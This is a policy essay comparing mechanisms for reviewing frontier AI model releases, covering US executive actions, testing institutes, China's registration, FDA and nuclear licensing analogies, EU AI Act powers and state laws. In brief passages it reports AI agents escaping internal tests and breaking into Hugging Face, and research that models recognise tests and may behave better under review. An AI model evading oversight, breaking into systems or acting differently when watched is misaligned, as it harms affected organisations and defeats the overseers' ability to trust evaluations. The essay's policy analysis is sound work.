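Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5's safeguards prompted the government's first intervention, which did not use this review. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the model, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology. Such controls can cover access by foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic probably could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, and it took both models offline for everyone. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the shutdown lasted nineteen days, which would mean it ended on about 1 July.

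This was a legal command, unlike anything in the June order. It shows that the government can stop a hosted model within days of its release. While Fable 5 was offline, hospitals with unrepaired flaws were safer but those using the model to find their own flaws were worse off, and neither group had any say in the decision. De Mooy notes that customers learned without warning that officials could shut off an important supplier, with no published criteria and no defined process for restoring it.

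The resident of a country with no frontier company was in an even weaker position. The directive treated her as part of the risk because of her nationality. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the bureau's powers, also exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

The decision may well have been right, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which is highly critical of the administration, accepts that it may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and the Brennan Center reports that a federal judge had found the department's "supply chain risk" label unconstitutional. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute influenced the Commerce Department.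 Because the government published no explanation, people outside it could not tell whether the decision was a sound security judgment or retaliation.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said that the government had requested the limited launch and that it had told the government who was taking part. Sam Altman called it "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

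De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations had access and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. A small security firm left off the list would not have known whom to ask for an explanation. OpenAI could have referred it to the government, and the government could have replied that the programme was voluntary and the customers were OpenAI's. Joint selection makes this likely because each side can say the other was responsible for an exclusion.

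### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework required by the June order was complete. The official gave no details but said the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* later reported some of the contents. Companies can submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, and nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

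That last provision leaves a large gap. A hosted model may be tested for a month, but the framework does not restrict published weights, which nobody can recall. The framework's defenders can reasonably reply that a restriction would achieve little once people have copied the weights. Intervention is useful before publication, but Axios describes a review that companies enter with closed models.

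In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it. Some of the companies under review therefore knew rules that the public could not see.

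### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, which answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The group has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and recommend the government's role in overseeing it. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures.

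Trump said the group would handle the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. This was the first sign in the American process that outsiders might be heard. A hospital association could use those contacts to explain how long repairs take, but the announcement gave it no right to a meeting or an answer.

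Clayton had also taken a position before any consultation began. In a 30 September interview, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and said existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms from AI. He compared his approach to aviation, where the government promoted flying and safety together. His critics can also use this comparison, because De Mooy lists aviation among the fields in which regulated companies get an explanation of a decision and can appeal against it.

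On 3 December members of the group met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. These dates make the accord's promises easier to check, although the White House account mentions no role for outsiders in doing so.

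### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Under a licensing rule, a company could not legally release a model without a public body's permission. The government says no such rule exists. Companies choose to take part, and the June order expressly disclaims any power to make them. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

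OpenAI has described its part as cooperation, calling the limited launch of GPT-5.6 a response to a request, though Altman disliked the result. The company also has reasons to want some official review. Just Security quotes an OpenAI executive who favoured mandatory evaluations and said of release decisions, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally."

Critics reply that a request means something different after the government has shut down a competitor's models. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto" licensing. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member who shares the administration's worries about dangerous models, uses almost the same words. Both rely heavily on timing, since OpenAI agreed to limit its launch two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. The timing is good evidence that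 OpenAI felt pressure, but it does not show how much. A company might accept a two-week delay just to stay on good terms with a government that is also its customer.

The critics are wrong by the strict definition, because a developer that ignored a request would break no law until officials found a power to use against it, but they are probably right in practice about the large American companies that sell closed models. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" the administration's existing approach.

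An ordinary licence would protect the developer better, because an applicant normally knows what it has to prove, gets a decision and can challenge a refusal. Hyperdimensional claimed in June that officials did not know what would satisfy them and so would refuse every request for a general release. The approval of GPT-5.6 in July shows this prediction was too pessimistic, but nobody published the standard the model had met.

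Informal control also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials treating the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. Just Security worries that leading companies will help write rules that keep smaller competitors out. This is plausible because the June order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group.

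### Why the government should have this power at all

Executive officials can do some things that a company board or a public hearing cannot. They may know from intelligence that a hostile state is seeking an ability that a new model has. They can warn the makers of vulnerable software and plan repairs across many industries. They can ask every American developer to wait under the same conditions, which reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful. A hospital that needs three weeks to fix a software flaw might benefit more from a confidential call between officials and a developer than from months of public argument.

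But delay has drawbacks that security officials may underestimate. According to Hyperdimensional, developers earn back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Developers also learn from wide use where safeguards are too strict or too weak, it says. Like the Stimson Center, it warns that long restrictions would concentrate power. These are reasons to keep reviews short and to make officials justify any extension.

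### Secret tests and published thresholds

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published test questions would let a developer train a model to pass them without making it safer. Attackers could also use them to learn which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, or to find flaws that nobody has repaired. Companies may share more about their models if they trust the government to keep that information secret.

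De Mooy accepts much of this and proposes publishing the thresholds while keeping the tests classified. Export rules have long worked this way, listing the encryption key length or hardware performance that brought a product under control, so companies knew their obligations without seeing the government's methods. For AI, the government would publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director reaches a decision.

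A published threshold for the computing used in training could serve as a first screen. Earlier American rules set it at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A company can calculate its total before training begins, but the total is a poor measure of danger. More efficient methods can produce the same capability with less computing, and later training can add new skills without exceeding the threshold. De Mooy therefore wants the threshold combined with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on whether the developer plans to publish the weights.

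Her proposal would also limit the reviewers' discretion. Each review would have a maximum length and end in one of five ways:

- release,
- release with conditions,
- limited deployment,
- a delay of fixed length to collect more evidence, or
- a restriction under a named law.

Officials would give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly statistics and prompt notice whenever a review led to a restriction.

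These rules would protect developers better than bystanders. If officials ran out of time, De Mooy's proposal would normally let the release go ahead. That is fair for a hosted model, but if the developer published the weights, the hospital would be permanently exposed to any risks the unfinished review had missed. A safer rule would let the developer host the model when time ran out but require a completed review before it published the weights. The appeal process also favors developers, who could contest a delay, while the hospital could not contest an approval.

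The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. The security firm could then at least find out whether it qualified. The research centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but they work for the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government.

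### Testing institutes in the United States and Britain

Both countries also have specialist institutes that test models but cannot block their release. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department and has no regulatory powers. Both began in 2023 as "safety" institutes, and both depend on developers to give them access voluntarily.

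Advice can still change a product. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The institutes can also publish information that a company might prefer to leave out. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. Their findings, published in November, gave outsiders an independent account of the model, but too late to object to its launch.

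Even this benefit depends on the government in power. The Congressional Research Service says that NIST's access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments a few days after the June order. Hyperdimensional cites reports that CAISI staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos and could not communicate with other agencies. Britain's institute could continue to publish, but it needs access to American models. Conner lists as an unanswered question whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

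### Registration in China

China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can block a launch. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator runs this process with its provincial offices. Baidu announced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after receiving approval.

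China publishes its test standard, and in that respect it is more open than the United States. Under a technical document issued in 2024, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. A company can therefore estimate before it applies whether it will pass.

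But China's standard mainly protects the state's idea of acceptable content. The first category of forbidden output is material that violates "core socialist values", and a model could pass by refusing political questions even if it is good at breaking into hospital software. China's system can stop a release, but the measures give the public no part in the assessment before launch. People can complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules.

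| Power of outsiders | US framework | US and UK institutes | China's registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know in time | No | No, published findings may follow the launch | No, though the regulator publishes lists of registered services |
| To be heard | No right, though the Super Intelligence Force may consult them | No right | Only through complaints about a service |
| To get reasons | No | Only test findings, when an institute publishes them | No, though the test standard is public |
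| Independent review | By officials, and outsiders cannot start it | By officials, and outsiders cannot start it | By officials, and outsiders cannot start it |
| To change or stop the decision | No, though the government can in some cases | No, and neither can the institutes | No, though the regulator can |

China's measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so developers probably do not have to register just to publish weights for use abroad. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and the American framework does not restrict these models either. Someone could use one of them to attack a hospital in a third country, and no government would have had to approve the model's release.

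## Public review bodies with hearings and written reasons

Many countries require a public agency to approve a medicine or a nuclear reactor before anyone can use it. A similar body for frontier models could give outsiders all five powers if a legislature built it from eight parts:

- a statute, so that neither a company nor a new president can abolish the body alone
- a published threshold that shows which models it must review
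- access to the model and to the developer's own test results
- a hearing for people whom the release may harm or help
- written reasons that answer the main objections
- a deadline for the decision
- power to refuse a release, attach conditions or recall a model
- an appeal to someone who did not make the decision

The review under Executive Order 14409 has a time limit and gives officials access to models, but it offers outsiders little because it has no hearing and no published reasons.

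### Drug approval in the United States

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The agency aims to decide on a drug with a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for a priority drug. In difficult cases it can consult an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, usually with a consumer representative. The committee meets in public, sets aside at least an hour for members of the public to speak, and takes a vote that the FDA does not have to follow.

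Daval and colleagues compared the votes of FDA advisory committees with the agency's decisions in *JAMA Health Forum* (2023). From 2010 to 2021, the FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that the committees supported and declined to approve 67% of those they opposed. These figures probably overstate the committees' influence, because FDA staff read the same evidence and may have reached the same view independently. The agency also chooses when to consult a committee, and it held 18 committee meetings in 2021, down from 50 in 2012.

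The FDA's best-known disagreement with a committee was over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 ten members voted that the main trial did not show that the drug worked, one was uncertain and none voted in favour. The FDA approved it the following June on different grounds, and three members resigned. The hearing put the experts' objections on record, and the agency had to defend its decision against them.

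Outsiders also use hearings to ask for faster approval. In 2016 patients and their families urged an FDA committee to support eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. The committee narrowly voted against it, but the FDA approved it anyway. Nobody can tell how much the testimony contributed, but the case shows that a hearing on a frontier model would probably draw people who need the model, along with those who fear it.

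People who miss the hearing can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or reverse an action. The agency must respond within 180 days, though it may answer only that it needs more time.

Critics worry about capture because fees from drug companies pay for more than half of the FDA's drug-review programme. The companies owe the fees whether or not the agency approves their drugs, which removes the most direct incentive to approve them. But the agency negotiates the fee programme with the industry every five years, so it still has a reason to keep companies content. An AI review body could avoid this by drawing its budget from general taxation or from a levy that the legislature sets without such negotiations.

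### Hearings on nuclear licences

The US Atomic Energy Act gives outsiders a stronger right. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers a licence, it must grant a hearing on request to any person "whose interest may be affected". Under its long-standing rules, people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor usually qualify. They must also raise at least one specific objection and support it with facts or expert opinion. A board of three judges, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, hears the evidence and gives written reasons, and the losing side can appeal to the commission.

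Outsiders have used this right to win licensing cases, though boards have rarely refused a licence. In January 1984 a board refused to license the almost finished Byron plant in Illinois, after local groups had challenged the quality of its construction. The owner had the work inspected again, and the board allowed the plant to operate later that year. In 1997 another board refused a licence for a uranium plant in Louisiana, partly because officials had not properly examined whether racial discrimination had influenced the choice of site. The commission overturned part of that ruling, but the company withdrew its application in 1998.

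A hospital could not use the 50-mile rule against an AI model, because anyone with an internet connection could use the model to attack it. It could instead show that it runs software the model can break into. The resident of a country with no frontier company would find this harder, so the statute would have to let foreign governments or hospital associations file on her behalf.

Taking part is also expensive. American law bars the commission from paying the costs of people who contest a licence, so they have to pay for their own lawyers and engineers. A small hospital challenging an AI developer would be in the same position unless the review body paid for an expert.

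Nuclear regulation has also raised concerns about capture. In 1974 Congress split the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, because critics doubted that it could do both jobs honestly. The opposite complaint is now more common in Washington, where supporters of nuclear power blame slow licensing for high costs. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set 18-month deadlines for licensing new reactors and to streamline its hearings.

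### The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, but it sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU. The Act presumes such risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that they will. They must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

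The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, under the European Commission's *Article 92*, evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

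The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes these powers more useful. Evaluators can demand the weights, the source code and the same access as the developer's employees, and can make the developer turn off logging that would show what they are testing. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, which is especially useful if the developer plans to publish the weights. It can do this only when there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, so it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

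### Who can start a European review

The AI Office can start an evaluation itself. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act Scientific Panel*) can also send it an alert about a model. An alert requires a simple majority of all members (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), so 31 experts would have to agree. The office then decides whether to evaluate the model.

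Members of the public have less access. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* lets anyone complain about certain AI systems, but it excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. A separate channel accepts those complaints, but only from downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A hospital could complain if it had built a chatbot on the model, but not if it only feared attacks by the model's users, although it might then have much more to lose.

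The right to a hearing is just as uneven. The Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to respond in writing to its findings before imposing a fine. A downstream provider whose complaint led to the case may comment before the Commission closes it. Other people whom the model might harm have no right to be heard under the regulation's hearing rules.

Outsiders have some influence through the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on the Act. In November its members elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-rights group (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The forum can raise a general problem with the Commission, but outsiders cannot use it to contest a particular release.

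### Whether the EU has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

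The summer's break-ins by AI agents were a harder case for the office. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had filed incident reports. But the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report incidents cannot help much when that happens, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

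It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened, because the agents were in internal tests and the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and that they expected formal proceedings in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had not restricted or recalled a model.

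Four months is too short to call the powers useless, since the Commission usually asks questions before it opens a case. But the first restriction will test whether the Commission is willing to confront an American company, and Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, ask EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removal from the market. They also want the EU to independently check developers' claims about their computing power and test results.

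For that, the office needs people who understand frontier models, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. Hiring outside experts for single evaluations eases the shortage. However, the Commission has to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months, and the best-qualified people often have. The office is still working out how to do the most thorough kind of evaluation. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on what access embedded evaluators should have and what they should be free to publish.

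### Rost's ratings

Rost compared AI governance arrangements including the FDA's review of AI medical devices, the AI Act, Britain's AI Security Institute and the voluntary commitments of frontier companies. The FDA reviews AI medical devices under different rules from drugs. Rost asked the same six questions about each arrangement and rated the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. "Strained" means an arrangement partly meets a requirement but needs reform to meet it fully.

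| Rost's question | FDA (AI devices) | EU AI Act | UK institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it justify its decisions publicly? | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Must the developer answer to an independent forum? | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Can outsiders correct or halt the system? | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Can affected people contest decisions? | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
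| Do the right levels of government hold the authority? | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Would it survive the failure of one part? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The FDA does best overall. Britain's institute fails on correction because it can only advise developers. The AI Act loses points partly because few national authorities were ready on time and because civil society groups lack the documents they need to audit AI systems.

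Rost designed the questions himself and was the only rater. He names three borderline ratings that another analyst might reverse, two of them about the AI Act. The FDA's "strong" rating for accountability could reasonably be "adequate", since the agency relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports after a device goes on sale. He also rated the AI Act on evidence from early 2026, before the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

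Rost's ratings can't show that an FDA for frontier models would work as well as the FDA does for medical devices. In his sample, the arrangements for the most capable models are the newest and weakest, so it is unclear whether they are weak because of their design or because such models are hard to oversee. The FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI. Patients can also refuse a device, which is partly why Rost rates their ability to contest decisions as adequate, whereas a hospital cannot refuse a model that someone else uses to attack it.

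Rost also notes that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, a limit that better institutions may not remove. He cites research in which models recognised tests with accuracy approaching 80%, so a model might behave better under review than after release. A review body should therefore treat a clean result as evidence rather than proof and keep the power to reopen the case.

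The FDA's practice of approving some medical device changes in advance would transfer well to AI. A manufacturer can get approval for a defined range of changes to its device, and needs a new review only for changes outside that range. An AI review body could do the same for routine updates, as long as the model gained no new dangerous ability.

### A 60-day review, day by day

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can break into hospital record systems, and a review body with all eight parts has 60 days to decide whether to allow it.

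- Day 1: The developer files its test results and its reasons for publishing, and gives the body's testers full access. The body announces the planned release and says that the model has strong cyber capabilities.
- Day 4: The testers find that the model can exploit a flaw in record software that many hospitals use. They warn the supplier and a hospital association privately.
- Day 10: Requests to take part close. The association objects to publication, and a patients' group asks for fast access so that researchers can use the model to look for treatments.
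- Day 25: The supplier finishes a repair. The association reports that hospitals need nine weeks to install it.
- Day 30: The testers report that the developer's safeguards work on a hosted model, but that anyone with the weights could remove them in a day.
- Day 38: The body holds its hearing. Both groups question the developer, and the body discusses the flaw in a closed session.
- Day 48: The body lets the developer host the model immediately but refuses publication until day 90. Its reasons explain why it accepted the hospitals' estimate and how the researchers can use the hosted version.
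- Day 55: The developer appeals, arguing that a rival is about to publish a similar model.
- Day 60: A separate panel finds no evidence of this and upholds the decision, but lets the developer return if the rival does publish.

The hospitals finish on day 88, two days before publication. They had a chance to change the decision because the body warned them on day 4 and took their nine weeks into account. But the delay makes the researchers wait 48 days for a hosted model that the testers had considered safe on day 30. A better procedure would have allowed an early partial decision.

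The closed session also means that the patients' group cannot answer evidence it has not seen, and an official could hide a weak case behind a claim of secrecy. British courts sometimes appoint a lawyer with security clearance to represent people excluded from secret hearings. A review body could do the same, although such a lawyer normally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the people she represents. Independent technical checks would also help, and the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors already have secure facilities and staff.

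Afterwards, the body should publish as much as it safely can. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a public summary show who made the decision and whether anyone challenged it. If officials withhold something, they should say why and for how long. They would never keep the record's existence secret, so the hospital would at least know that someone had considered its objection.

The statute must also specify what happens if the body misses its deadline. As with the executive review, the safer default would allow hosting but not publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose publishing how long it takes to build a model and how long to check one. If developers needed 40 days to build a new model and the body needed 60 to review it, the body would fall further behind with each model.

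### When a review is worth the delay

A review is worth its delay if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds what the delay costs. This gives a simple break-even rule:

chance of serious harm × share of that harm the review prevents × size of the harm > cost of the delay

If a release has a 2% chance of leading to attacks costing $20 billion, and a review would prevent a quarter of this harm, the review's expected saving is 0.02 × 0.25 × $20 billion, or $100 million. If each day of delay costs $1 million in lost sales, slower research and unrepaired software, a 60-day review costs $60 million and is worth it. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are illustrative.

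| Situation | Chance of harm | Share prevented | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 25% | $100 million | $60 million | Yes |
| The model has no new dangerous skill | 0.2% | 25% | $10 million | $60 million | No |
| A rival is about to release a similar model | 2% | 5% | $20 million | $60 million | No |
| The review takes 180 days | 2% | 25% | $100 million | $180 million | No |
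| The developer will publish the weights | 2% | 60% | $240 million | $60 million | Yes |

The second row supports a threshold, because reviewing every harmless model would waste most of the delay. The last row reflects the assumption that review prevents more harm when the developer cannot correct a mistake later. Nobody knows the chance of harm precisely, so it is easier to calculate the chance at which a review breaks even. In the starting case, that is $60 million divided by a quarter of $20 billion, or 1.2%. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the real chance is above or below that figure.

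The rule treats a dollar of lost sales the same as a dollar of damage to a hospital, even though the developer chose to take part and the hospital did not. It also fails in the worst cases, because even a tiny chance of everyone's death would justify a review of almost any length. Reviewers should therefore apply the rule to each extension separately and ask how much more harm another month would prevent. Another month may prevent no further harm if the testers have nothing left to check.

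Reviews and the delays they cause also burden small developers more. A review that costs $5 million in staff and paperwork takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Large companies could use hearings to slow a competitor. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would exempt most small firms, and fees could rise with revenue. The body could refuse to hear a company whose only complaint was that it would lose customers to a release. These measures would reduce incumbents' advantage but not remove it, because a small developer with a dangerous model would still need the review.

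### Constitutional limits in the United States

An American review body could face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it occurs. A law requiring permission to publish model weights might count as a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that such a law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The closest case is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. A district court treated his source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher believe the appeal court did not extend this to object code, which gives instructions to a machine. Weights look more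 like object code. But Bernstein's case set no binding precedent, and Mark and Scher both work for organisations that worry about advanced AI, so a developer's lawyers would probably read the case differently.

Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing procedure with proper safeguards, even if weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film-licensing law because it did not guarantee a prompt decision and prompt court review. The 60-day limit and the appeal would therefore help the review body in court. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

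The body would also need clear authority from Congress, because courts applying the major questions doctrine expect such authority before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. A power to block frontier models would almost certainly qualify. It would therefore be legally risky for the president to create the body under existing export control or safety laws.

Mark and Scher regard slow rulemaking as the largest obstacle to an approval system. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and answer public comments before the rule takes effect, which can take more than a year. By then, a threshold designed for last year's models may be out of date. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the kinds of danger into the statute and letting the agency update the tests under a faster procedure. Congress would also have to say when a developer becomes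 entitled to release a model, since a company that is already entitled to do so can demand a fair hearing before the government takes that right away.

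## Legislatures, state laws and popular votes

Only a legislature can create a review body with clear power to refuse a release, and the American state laws passed so far do not create one. A legislature can also deal with releases itself, in four ways:

- It can write rules that every release must follow.
- It can make developers hand over information.
- It can question executives in public.
- It can approve or reject a particular release.

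Suppose again that a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can break into hospital record systems. A rule helps hospitals only if its drafters foresaw this kind of danger, and information helps only if somebody acts on it before the developer publishes the weights. A congressional committee can subpoena executives and make them answer under oath, but hearings usually follow an accident. For example, the Senate scheduled its 2026 hearing on rogue AI agents after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A legislature could settle the matter by voting on the release, but legislatures seldom vote on single cases.

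### Why legislatures seldom decide single cases

Many statutes once let officials decide individual cases but allowed one house of Congress to cancel the decision. In 1975 the House of Representatives used this power against Jagdish Chadha, a former student whom officials had allowed to stay in the country after his visa expired. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that the House had acted unconstitutionally, because Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. A statute therefore could not let the Senate or a committee veto the release of an AI model.

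The Congressional Review Act of 1996 stays within this limit. Both houses can cancel a new agency rule by joint resolution, but the president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto. A minority of senators cannot block the vote with a filibuster. The Act covers only agency rules, so it does not apply to a release that a company decides on by itself. It also excludes rules that apply to one party, so it probably would not cover a review body's approval of one model.

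Congress could create a similar fast procedure for blocking model releases, but a president who favoured a release could still veto the resolution. Congress can also block arms sales by joint resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

An ordinary law can also target one product. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Ten months passed between the first House vote and the deadline, and Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. An AI developer could publish a model's weights at any point during a similar delay.

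A parliament can decide individual cases when there are few of them, as Finland's did with nuclear plants. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government had to submit its decision in principle on each new plant to parliament, which could overturn it. In 2002 members voted 107 to 92 to allow the country's fifth reactor, which began regular production in 2023. Months of debate added little time to a project that took two decades. Frontier developers release several models a year, so a parliament that voted on each one would either cause long delays or approve models without much thought.

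### What five state laws give the public

Legislatures have done much more with general rules and demands for information. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills introduced in 46 American states by July 2026. Five enacted laws are most relevant to frontier releases. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. In September 2026 California added SB 813 and AB 1405, which both concern the people who audit AI.

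| Law | Who receives information | Who audits | Who enforces | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The public and the state's emergency office | Nobody has to | The attorney general | No |
| California SB 813 | A state agency and the legislature, about auditors | State-designated private bodies, if a developer hires one | The agency, which can end a designation | No |
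| California AB 1405 | A state agency and the public, about auditors | Registered private auditors | The agency, which can remove auditors from its register | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The public and the Department of Financial Services | Nobody has to | The department and the attorney general | Not on safety grounds |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general | A private auditor hired by the developer, yearly from 2028 | The attorney general, and the agency for missing filings | Only over a missing filing or fee |

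The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version drops the prohibition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that it closely follows California's law. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar prohibition.

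New York's Department of Financial Services can still write further rules, a power California lacks. The department could ask for more detailed disclosures without a new statute. A power to block releases would be much harder to read into the Act, because lawmakers had just removed the prohibition from it.

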